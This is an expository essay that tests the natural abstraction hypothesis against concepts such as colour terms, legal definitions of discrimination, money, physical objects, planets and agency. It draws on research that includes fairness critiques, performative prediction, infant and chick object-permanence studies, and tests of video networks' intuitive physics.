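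Colour words give a more direct test of boundaries, because researchers can show people the same colour samples and ask what each one is called. Some languages have only a few basic colour words, and many use a single word for green and blue. In *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used naming data from English and 110 languages of non-industrial societies to test whether these differences follow a rule.

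They treated a set of colour words as a compromise between two aims. A language with one colour word would be as simple as possible but would tell listeners nothing. A language with a separate word for each of the 330 samples in the survey would be very precise, but a speaker would need up to 8.4 bits of information to specify a word. Between these extremes, there is a limit to how precise a language can be for a given level of complexity. Formally, the best systems minimise

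I(M; W) − β · I(W; U)

where I(M; W) is the information that the word W carries about the colour M in the speaker's mind, and measures complexity. I(W; U) is the information that the word carries about U, the actual colour that the listener has to identify, and measures accuracy. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth relative to simplicity.

The languages in the survey all came close to the limit, while nearly all the conceivable ways of sorting 330 colours into groups would be far from it. Small differences in β explained much of the variation between the languages. Speakers of different languages therefore have different colour concepts, but light and human vision keep languages within a narrow family of good systems. Features of each community, such as how much its members need to talk about colour, affect which of these systems it uses.

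As β rises, new categories appear in the best systems at particular values, so the number of categories goes up in steps. But the boundaries between categories are soft, and speakers name the colours near them inconsistently. Colour concepts are therefore roughly discrete in number but continuous at their boundaries, which may help explain why Wentworth and the critics of discreteness can both find supporting examples.

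Everyone in the survey has human eyes, so the results can't show what a learner with other senses would do. They also leave open whether people need a shared cultural history to reach efficient systems. *Communicating Artificial Neural Networks Develop Efficient Color-Naming Systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) tests the role of history with pairs of networks playing a game in which one sees a colour and sends a signal, and the other has to pick out that colour from alternatives. The networks had no human words to learn from, but the systems of signals they invented were about as efficient as human ones and varied in a similar way. When the networks could send continuous signals instead of separate symbols, their systems became more complex and lost this efficiency. The networks received the colours in coordinates based on human vision, so this experiment also can't show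 what a learner with other senses would do.

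## Finding out whether social practice makes the concept

The networks in the colour game developed efficient categories without a culture to learn from. They seem unlikely to develop the concept of discrimination in American employment law the same way, because courts, employers and voters maintain that concept and argue about it. Researchers on fairness in machine learning still have to define discrimination, because their programs help decide who gets a job or a loan.

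Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named the formalism trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a critique of this work. They argue that being procedural, contextual and contestable is part of what "fairness" and "discrimination" mean.

The concepts are procedural because it matters how a decision was made. An American employer who fires someone for their race breaks the law, but one who fires the same person for another reason generally does not. A definition based only on outcomes can't distinguish these cases, because the outcome is the same. The concepts are contextual because people draw distinctions all the time, and you have to know a particular society to tell which ones are wrongful. They are contestable because legislation, court cases and campaigns keep changing them, as a democracy is meant to allow.

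### The 80% guideline

In 1978, four US agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests. They cover disparate impact, or adverse impact, which occurs when a practice that formally treats everyone the same disadvantages one group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's hiring rate is 70% of the men's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) says agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact.

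In a 2015 paper cited by Selbst and colleagues, Feldman and other computer scientists turned the 80% rule into a free-standing formula for measuring bias, which they called "disparate impact". A programmer can calculate it for any hiring algorithm and adjust the algorithm until it passes.

The guideline has exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 60%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 80%, so the agencies may disregard such small numbers. If an employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 84%, but chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the agencies may still find adverse impact. They may also find it if the employer discouraged one group from applying. This might not show up in the hiring rates, since an employer who scared off most women might hire the rest at the same rate as men.

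Evidence of adverse impact is also only the first step in a legal procedure. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The person complaining can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A fire service that makes applicants carry a heavy hose upstairs might hire women at half the rate of men and still win at the second and third steps. An employer who got the same ratio from a personality quiz might lose, even though the formula gives both the same score.

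A longer formula could include all three steps, but it would have to contain the terms "job related" and "business necessity", which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act does not define. A court would still have to judge whether they applied, so a program could not calculate the answer from hiring records.

The meaning of disparate impact is also disputed. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's legal advisers conclude that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. On their reading, disparate impact is a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. They also argue that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race.

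Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the other side in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the law should test whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An AI screener can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and a search for intent could easily miss this. The two sides could agree on every hiring rate and still disagree about whether an employer had discriminated.

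### When two formulas conflict

Selbst and colleagues also argue that we can't use mathematics to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. Their example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group.

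Both can be true, as these invented figures for two groups of 100 people show:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| People with a high-risk label | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, how many reoffend | 36 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People with a low-risk label | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, how many reoffend | 4 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

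The labels are equally reliable in both groups. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B. Researchers have proved that no score can equalise both the reliability of the labels and the error rates unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

The proof shows that a court must give something up, but it doesn't show what. Selbst and colleagues think that choice has to depend on the setting. An employer whose first screen lets through a weak candidate has a little extra work at the interview stage, but a defendant may stay in jail if a court's score wrongly marks them as dangerous. The proof is still useful, because without it each side could go on hoping for a score that satisfied everyone.

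### How arguments over a definition end

Selbst and colleagues borrow two terms from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who study the history of technology, to explain how one definition prevails. A new technology goes through a period of *interpretive flexibility*, when different groups want it to solve different problems and favour different versions. *Closure* comes when the groups that matter consider the problem solved and one version prevails. It may prevail because it is the best version or because it has the most powerful backers.

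Groups can also reach closure by redefining the problem as one they already know how to solve. Selbst and colleagues worry that this could happen to fairness. If everyone who builds these systems agrees that fairness has a mathematical definition, they may call a system fair because it satisfies the formula, regardless of what happens when people use the system.

One test of the natural abstraction hypothesis is whether researchers with different starting points arrive at equivalent definitions. Closure complicates this test. The researchers might agree only because they use the same software, read the same papers or need a common standard to publish. Agreement is much better evidence when they didn't know of each other's work and wanted the definition for different purposes.

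Selbst and colleagues say that designers can avoid the trap without rejecting mathematics. Different formulas can solve different groups' problems. They advise designers to make their value judgements visible and to give people a way to challenge the results, for example by letting a defence lawyer dispute a risk score before a judge. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, take a similar position. They would accept a formal model of a value if it is reasonably related to that value and people use it for a purpose that supports the value. They add that formal models can reveal legitimate disagreements, as the proof about risk scores did.

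### Checking what a formula measures

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to definitions of fairness. A *construct* is the thing a researcher wants to measure, such as the quality of an employee, and an *operationalisation* is the procedure used to measure it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of measuring employees' quality by their past salaries. If a company has paid women less for the same work, this measure will rate them as worse employees.

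*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts. One of their cases is a widely used score that rates teachers by changes in their students' test results. The checks below are illustrations of how each part might apply to it:

| Part of construct validity | What to check about the teacher score |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether it looks plausible to people who know about teaching |
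| Content | Whether it covers every important part of teaching |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with other measures, such as classroom observation |
| Discriminant | Whether it partly tracks something else, such as family income |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related outcomes, such as students' later success |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports what researchers already know about good teaching |
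| Consequential | What happens when schools use it, such as more drilling for tests |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade the output of other systems.

These checks add something that the conditions for a natural latent leave out. Jacobs and Wallach describe a measurement of someone's height as the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If errors in measuring a person's height are independent and average zero, true height mediates between two batches of measurements and can be estimated almost exactly from a large batch. Height is then an approximate natural latent over the batches. But the measurements might be a man's own claims on dating websites, and Jacobs and Wallach cite a study which found that men exaggerate their height more often than women and by larger amounts. The natural latent over two large batches of his claims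 is the height he tends to claim, which satisfies both conditions but is the wrong variable if we want to measure his true height.

COMPAS has the same weakness. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, arrest records there will consistently reflect both how much crime people commit and how often the police catch them. Many learners might agree on this mixed variable, but that would not make it a measure of crime.

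Checking validity requires some prior idea of what the construct is. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish arguments about how best to measure fairness, among people who share an understanding of it, from arguments about values, among people who don't. They want people to argue about values openly, because those whom a system affects can seldom follow the argument in mathematical form. The dispute over the 80% guideline is about values. The Office of Legal Counsel and Burrows could both apply the check for content correctly, with the Office faulting the ratio for leaving out intent and Burrows faulting it for leaving out the demands of the job.

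*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find what a definition has left out. It defines a *misabstraction* as a representation that omits something about its setting and causes trouble when people use it there. Every abstraction omits detail, so an omission counts only if it matters where the abstraction is used. An analyst picks a setting, identifies the missing factor, and traces how the omission makes the designers' picture differ from the users', what limitation this creates and what harm could follow.

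De Troya and colleagues applied this to documents in which the Dutch public employment service invited companies to build a system that matches jobseekers to jobs. The documents promised better matches but didn't specify how to measure a good match, and they didn't require checks that the system worked equally well for different groups. A company could therefore meet every requirement with a system that showed some groups fewer suitable jobs. The documents covered privacy law in detail but did not mention discrimination law. Nobody had built the system yet, so the harms De Troya and colleagues described were predictions.

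### Money as a natural latent

A concept that depends on social practice can still be a natural abstraction, as Wentworth accepts. Money, for example, is constructed in Haslanger's constitutive sense, but it can still meet the two conditions for a natural latent.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country uses either silver or shells as money, and an observer thinks each equally likely. In every town, 90% of trades use the country's money and 10% use the other material. Given which material is the money, the trades are independent. Let X₁ be the trades the observer sees in one town and X₂ those in another, far away.

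The identity of the material used as money mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂. Once the observer knows that silver is money, trades in one town give no further information about trades in the other. Redundancy depends on how many trades the observer sees. One trade leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which material is money, and 20 trades leave less than 0.0001 bits. Over two batches of 20 trades, the material's identity is therefore very nearly a natural latent. By Theorem 1, any other learner's latent variable that mediates between the batches must contain almost all of this information.

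Real towns have more in common than their currency. Even someone who knows that Americans pay in dollars can learn about the price of bread in Ohio from its price in Oregon, so the currency alone does not mediate between the two places. But it is redundant, because a day's trade in either place reveals it, and that is all Theorem 1 requires of it. A learner that accounts for everything the two places share must therefore include what people there use as money.

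The theorem doesn't show that the practice will last. If the government switched from silver to shells, a learner trained on last year's trades would make bad predictions.

The result also depends on which places the observer compares. A day's trade in Tokyo doesn't reveal what shopkeepers in Paris accept, so "the euro" is not redundant across the two cities. A more general concept of money, meaning whatever people accept because they expect others to accept it, might be useful in both. To test that, researchers would have to compare many societies, including some without money.

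Forgery is a harder case. A perfect forgery that every shopkeeper accepts works in trade like a genuine note, so an observer who sees only trades will count it as money. The law does not, because of where the note came from. An observer who also watched banks and courts could learn the difference. Two learners who observe different things could therefore arrive at different concepts, "what people accept" and "what the law counts as money", and a formula that is right about one could be wrong about the other.

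### Definitions that change what they define

A definition can change the practice it describes. One example is Hacking's looping, in which people change in response to a classification. Selbst and colleagues mention people who game their credit scores and academics who game publication counts. The COMPAS questionnaire gave defendants a reason to lie by asking how many of their friends had been arrested.

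*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of feedback mathematically. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. In the paper's example, a bank decides that a borrower is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let θ be a model's settings or, for present purposes, a published definition. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results once people start using θ. Ordinary statistics assumes that the data would be the same whatever θ was. Perdomo and colleagues let them differ, and study what happens when someone keeps refitting the model to the latest data:

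θₙ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), for Z drawn from D(θₙ)

Here Z is an observation and ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly θ fits it.

Suppose a health agency defines "regular exercise" as t hours a week. Every year it surveys people who say they exercise regularly and changes t to their average. Suppose also that the published definition influences how much they exercise, so that their average is 1 + 0.5t. If t starts at 0, the first survey gives 1. Publishing 1 raises the average to 1.5, and publishing 1.5 raises it to 1.75. Each revision halves the distance to 2, where the definition would match the practice exactly because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

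Perdomo and colleagues call such an endpoint *performatively stable*, which means that the definition is the best fit to the data it produces. They prove that refitting converges to a single stable point under three conditions, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states as follows:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As θ varies, the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least γ.
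- The loss is β-jointly smooth. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data.
- The data are ε-sensitive, with ε < γ/β. Changing θ by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If the agency uses squared error as its loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. In the example, ε is 0.5 if the definition shifts everyone's exercise equally.

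If any of the conditions fails, refitting may never settle. Suppose each extra hour in the definition added a whole hour to the practice, making the average 1 + t. The agency would publish 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If people instead reacted against the definition, making the average 1 − t, the agency would alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, even though a definition of 0.5 would be stable. Refitting may still converge when people react strongly, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

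A definition can also become stable and still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias increases with the strength of the prediction. The stable prediction is accurate, but a stronger one gives a lower average loss because it makes the coin easier to predict. An official who classifies people and cares only about fit has a similar incentive to make them more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can even be the worst choice available when each choice is judged by the data it produces.

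More recent work weakens the conditions by allowing mixtures of models. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that certain learning methods produce an approximately stable mixture however the data change in response. Such a mixture may suit a website that can show different recommendations to different visitors. It is less useful for a legal definition, because people could hardly plan around a law that a court picked at random from several versions.

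The mathematics captures only part of looping. Perdomo and colleagues assume that publishing the same model twice, at different times, produces the same distribution of data. But people remember earlier definitions and may organise against them. A group might reject the classification and demand a different one, and adjusting the value of t would not meet that demand.

### Questions that tell the cases apart

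**Would the concept survive a change of practice?** Two parts of a sealed gas would still have the same temperature if people threw away every thermometer, but silver coins would stop being money if people no longer accepted them, even though they would weigh the same. The concept of money could survive this, because people would probably start using something else as money. So it helps to ask separately whether the same things would still count as instances and whether the concept would still be useful. Researchers can rarely change a practice themselves, but they can compare places with different laws, or one place before and after a reform.

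**Does publishing a definition change the concept?** A definition that fits well may do so because publishing it changed what people do. Someone who first studied the exercise example after it had settled would find a definition of 2 hours and an average of 2 hours, and might conclude that the agency had discovered a fact about exercise. But if the agency then published 3, the average would move to 2.5, whereas it would stay at 2 if the agency had discovered an independent fact. The size of the movement matters too. For a pure convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, people do whatever the published rule requires, so any rule would fit perfectly once it was in force. In practice other things change at the same time, so the best test would be to publish different definitions in similar regions and wait long enough for people to respond.

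**Who may revise it?** Zoologists stopped classing whales as fish because of what they had learned about whales, and anyone with better evidence could have challenged them. A government can withdraw a coin simply by deciding to, and that decision may be unwise, but it isn't a mistake about what the coin was.

People also disagree about who has the authority to revise the concept of disparate impact. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine into employment law in 1971, and Congress overrode part of a later ruling in 1991. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face liability. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.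 According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected a final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and said that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines in their own way. A hiring program with the 80% ratio in its code would keep using it regardless of these decisions until a programmer changed it.

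## Judging definitions of a physical object

Physical objects are the easiest case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gear turns as one piece whatever anyone decides, whereas courts and agencies can change what counts as disparate impact. A formal definition of "object" therefore has a good chance of describing something many learners would find, although people still have to choose where to draw the concept's boundary.

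### A turning gear

The post *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of measuring the atoms in several tiny patches of a spinning gear. Averaging the atoms' motion around the gear's centre in any one patch gives an estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, so rotation speed is redundant over the patches. Mediation also holds approximately. Each atom mainly pushes on its neighbours, so once the rotation speed is known, the rattling of atoms in one patch carries almost no information about atoms far away.

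The post suggests patches of a hundred or so atoms, which is too few to measure a gear's rotation. At room temperature, an iron atom jitters at about 210 metres a second along any given line. Averaging over 100 atoms reduces the error tenfold, to 21 metres a second, but the rim of a gear with a 5-centimetre radius turning 1,000 times a minute moves at only about 5 metres a second. With 18 million atoms, the error falls to about 1% of the rim's speed. That patch is only about 60 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair, so the post's argument still works with larger patches.

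Rigid bodies have two summaries of this kind. The first is the six numbers that give a chair's position and orientation, which someone who knows the chair's shape can work out from any one part. The second is the shape, which is redundant over time because it is the same on Monday as on Friday.

The fit is only approximate. If an observer measures the tilt of a one-centimetre piece of chair leg with an error of a hundredth of a radian, the estimated position of a point a metre away will be off by a centimetre. Hitting a gear with a hammer also makes distant patches vibrate together, so the gear's rotation no longer explains everything they share. The natural latent then has to include the vibration, as it already had to include the temperature.

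Other things fit the definition less well. If we know where one end of a slack rope is, we know only that the other end is within a rope's length. A dividing cell starts with one position and ends with two, with no exact moment when one becomes two. The parts of a disassembled watch do not move together, but the owner still calls them a watch. Conversely, a cup on a moving train moves with the seats but is not part of the same object.

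### Finding the edges by pushing

Pushing the cup is one way to distinguish it from the train. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) base a definition on this idea, which they take from Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard who argues that young infants see the world as bounded units that move as wholes. A Spelke segment is a group of pixels in an image that would move together if something pushed the thing they show.

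Venkatesh and colleagues trained a network, SpelkeNet, on internet videos to predict motion. They then gave it a still image, specified that one spot moves in a certain direction, and recorded what else the network predicted would move. Repeating these "virtual pokes" many times shows which pixels keep moving together. A logo printed on a bottle moves with the bottle, so it doesn't count as a separate object.

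SpelkeNet found these segments more accurately than Segment Anything, a widely used program trained on labelled outlines. The comparison gives SpelkeNet an advantage, because Segment Anything picks out visually distinct regions and so often outlines the logo too. But SpelkeNet learned without labelled objects, so its success is some evidence that a learner can find movable units from motion alone.

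People still decided what counted as a correct answer. For the main set of 500 test images, the researchers took outlines from an existing collection and removed sky, ground and things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. Even a sink will move if pulled hard enough, so the definition needs a limit on force. That limit doesn't follow from physics, but once someone sets it, whether something moves is a matter of fact.

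### Infants and chicks

If objects are natural abstractions, creatures without language should recognise them. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) claims that humans have six early systems of "core knowledge". The object system includes the expectations that objects move on continuous paths and don't pass through each other. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* notes that shape is missing from one of Spelke's lists of criteria, although children rely heavily on shape when they sort things. Leaving shape out makes sense for tracking a thing as it moves, since a blanket is still one object after someone folds it. A definition based on rigid bodies would be narrower than the infant's concept.

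Much of the evidence comes from *violation of expectation* experiments, which measure whether infants look longer at an impossible event than at a similar possible one. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes a study in which infants of three and a half months looked longer when a drawbridge seemed to swing through the place where an object was hidden. But nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another.

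Infants may also look longer simply because an object is new. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer when an experimenter secretly swapped an object, but also when they simply saw a new one. Only social looking distinguished the two cases, with more of it after the secret swap. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* measured pupil size instead and found evidence that infants keep track of hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object instead that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in the individual.

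Experiments on newborn chicks can control everything the animal sees. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks in virtual worlds where an object kept moving behind one of two screens. Four chicks always saw it come out from behind the same screen, while the other four always saw it come out from behind the opposite screen, which no continuous path could explain. The two patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw them thousands of times. In the test, the object stayed hidden, and all eight chicks spent more time by the screen it had gone behind.

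All eight chicks showed the effect, which is good evidence, despite the small sample, that the expectation doesn't depend on language or custom. Four of them kept the expectation even though their own experience contradicted it. This is evidence against the simplest account of convergence, in which learners acquire the concept by summarising what they see. Wood and colleagues suggest that waves of activity in the retina before hatching, which move like small objects, may train the brain in advance. Evolution may have favoured brains that develop this way because real objects persist. If so, the persistence of real objects still explains the concept, but a learner without that evolutionary history might not acquire it.

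Experience matters too. In other experiments, chicks raised with visibly jumping objects had impaired object permanence. The same surroundings can also lead to different concepts. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), almost all the chicks learned to recognise an object from new angles, while machines trained in matching virtual worlds tended to recognise it only from particular views.

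### Networks that learn from video

Neural networks have no such evolutionary history, so they are a better test of what a learner can get from experience alone. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. An encoder turns the video into a more abstract representation, and a predictor fills in the representation of the missing part rather than its pixels.

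As in the infant experiments, the researchers showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. They measured how far its predictions were from what happened next and called this error "surprise". A pair counted as correct if the impossible video had the larger error, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

Untrained networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys, so the design of the network can't explain the result. A network that predicted pixels did only slightly better than untrained ones. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video scored over 70%. But training didn't significantly improve performance on solidity or collisions, so the network seemed to learn more about whether objects persist than about how they affect each other. Garrido and colleagues also chose the length of video that gave each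 network its best score, so these figures are best cases.

The scores fell on a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) report that V-JEPA dropped from 98% to 54%, and that its successor, V-JEPA 2, reached about 58%. People scored 96%. Training on footage closer to an infant's experience didn't help. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50%.

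Later experiments cast doubt on whether prediction error measures physical impossibility. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In some videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, which is possible only if it lands on the platform, and in others it kept falling, which is possible only through the hole. V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the ball stopped, in both settings. Its error depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether the movement was possible.

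A correct overall score can also come from the wrong part of the video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error over a whole video with the error at the place and time of the violation. For one small V-JEPA model, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs early in training and about 11% by the end.

The most direct test of object permanence is in Xie and Alanwar's *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026). They hid a ball from V-JEPA 2 and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. With the rest of the scene visible, the prediction for a moving ball switched to "absent" within 0.3 seconds. Yet the encoder's representation still contained information that the predictions didn't use, enough to tell whether a closed box held the ball 3.5 seconds later.

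Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on simulated balls and boxes. It learned to predict that the ball would be in the box, and its IntPhys score rose from 84% to 93%. But training without boxes raised the score by a similar amount, so a high score doesn't show that a network predicts that hidden objects will persist.

Networks that generate video have similar trouble. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 of them pairs of similar images that should lead to opposite outcomes. Guessing would get both images right 25% of the time, but no network scored above 5.3% on simulated scenes. A network that produces the same outcome for both images will never get both right, which could explain the scores below chance.

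Networks trained on video alone therefore seem to learn which visible things move together more reliably than they learn that hidden things persist. This is evidence about convergence, and it doesn't count against permanence as a property of objects, since the ball is still in the box whether or not a network predicts it.

### Planets and fish

A concept's boundary can be a matter of choice even when everyone agrees on the facts. In 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union voted on the meaning of "planet". Astronomers had recently found Eris, a distant body about the size of Pluto, and expected to find more. The definition they adopted requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. An earlier draft without that condition would have given the solar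 system 12 planets, including Pluto, Eris and the asteroid Ceres.

A realist can reply that the vote was about a word and that the groups it chose between are real. The astronomer Steven Soter compared each body's mass with the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Each of the eight planets has thousands of times as much mass as its neighbours combined, while Ceres has about a third of its neighbours' mass and Pluto less than a tenth. Alien astronomers would find the same gap, whatever they called the bodies.

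This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle which difference the word "planet" should mark. Many planetary scientists prefer roundness, because round bodies tend to have layers and geological activity whatever their orbits. Whether a body clears its orbit also depends on where it is, so by that definition a planet moved far enough from the Sun would stop being one. The facts rule out many definitions but leave at least two good ones. Wentworth's claim that an approximate definition is enough to identify a concept doesn't hold here, because the rough idea of a planet fits both.

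Zoology has a similar problem with fish. Carnap approved of zoologists for excluding whales from the fish, but a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout. Any group that contains the trout, the lungfish and all the descendants of their common ancestor also contains cows, whales and people. Zoologists can accept that result, leave out the lungfish, or group fish by body form instead of ancestry. Ancestry better predicts an animal's genes and skeleton, while body form better predicts how it swims and breathes. This fits the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows several good groupings.

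A legal definition can match neither grouping. In 2022, a California appeals court ruled that the state could protect bumblebees as "fish" because the relevant statute defined fish to include invertebrates. That definition may be useful for conservation, but we can't infer from it that bees have other traits of fish, such as gills.

### When a discovery changes the theory

A definition can also fail when people learn something new about the things it describes. In 1665, Robert Hooke published drawings of the cells in cork, a kind of bark. People kept the concept of a tree when they learned that trees are made of cells, but a formal definition might not have survived. If someone had defined a tree as a tall plant with a trunk of continuous, uniform material, the discovery of cells would have meant that nothing was a tree. A definition that mentioned only the height and the woody trunk would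 still have applied.

A natural latent could fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher before Hooke had found a summary of everything visible to the naked eye that two samples of trees had in common. A microscope would reveal that the samples also share their cell structure, so the old summary would no longer mediate between them. The researcher can keep the concept by defining "tree" as whatever summary satisfies the conditions, and letting its content grow as people observe more. But such a definition doesn't determine what a tree is until someone has specified the samples and the observations.

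Some discoveries change which things a concept covers. Ancient Greek astronomers defined planets as bodies that wander against the background of the stars, so they counted the Sun and Moon but not the Earth. After Copernicus, astronomers added the Earth and removed the Sun. The old definition is still exact, but it groups bodies that have little else in common.

The concept of an object has changed much as the concept of a tree did. A definition that required an object to be solid matter without gaps would have failed when physicists learned about atoms. A definition that requires an object's parts to move together still works, because it doesn't depend on what the parts are made of.

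### Facts and choices in a definition

Suppose an engineer needs a household robot to leave objects intact, and defines an object as a connected piece of matter that moves as a whole when someone pushes it with 20 newtons of force, about the weight of two litres of water. Whether a particular vase meets this definition is a question of fact the engineer could settle with a spring balance. The engineer could also be wrong about objects in general, for example by assuming they stop existing when the robot can't see them, or that one small patch is enough to locate a whole rope.

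The engineer chose the 20-newton limit and the requirement that the parts be connected, and has to justify both by what the robot is for. Under this definition, the robot would protect the vase but not the watch in pieces on the bench. It would also ignore a child's sandcastle, which crumbles under a push of 20 newtons. With a low enough limit, the robot might protect the sandcastle, but also every loose clod of earth in the garden.

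## Judging definitions of an agent

Pushing a vase shows whether it moves as one piece, but no comparable test settles whether something is an agent, and researchers disagree about where agency begins. Their usual borderline case is a thermostat, which turns a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. People readily say it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but few would insist that they meant it literally.

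### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes his three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's physical properties, and the design stance uses knowledge of how it works. In the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to the system and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

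We can predict that a thermostat will turn the heater on by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 17. The prediction is correct, but the design stance gives it more simply, since the switch closes below 20 degrees. The intentional stance is more useful for a chess computer. Hardly anyone could work out its next move from the program, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

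Usefulness depends on who is predicting, so agency seems to depend on the observer too. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. A thermostat's 1,000 on-or-off outputs take 1,000 bits to list, but anyone who has the temperatures can reproduce them from the rule "on below 20". Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

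Attributing beliefs involves another choice. To say that the thermostat believes the room is cold, someone has to pair the states of its sensor with states of the room. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) calls this pairing an interpretation map and lets the observer choose it. The map has to meet certain conditions, so the observer can't attribute just any beliefs.

Critics object that a successful prediction doesn't explain anything. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) distinguishes predicting behaviour from finding the mechanism that starts an action. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because it makes behaviour the mark of agency, and unreliable, because behaviour can mislead. If a timer set by guesswork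 happened to match the weather all winter, it would leave the same record as a thermostat, and the difference would appear only when the weather changed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a middle position and treats the usefulness of attributing agency as good evidence of real agency, but the timer example shows that such evidence can still mislead.

### Whether the system would adapt

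*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that connects what it observes with what it does, if its actions had different effects. This definition excludes the timer. It also excludes a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly. The rock stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would not be larger if the pipe were wider.

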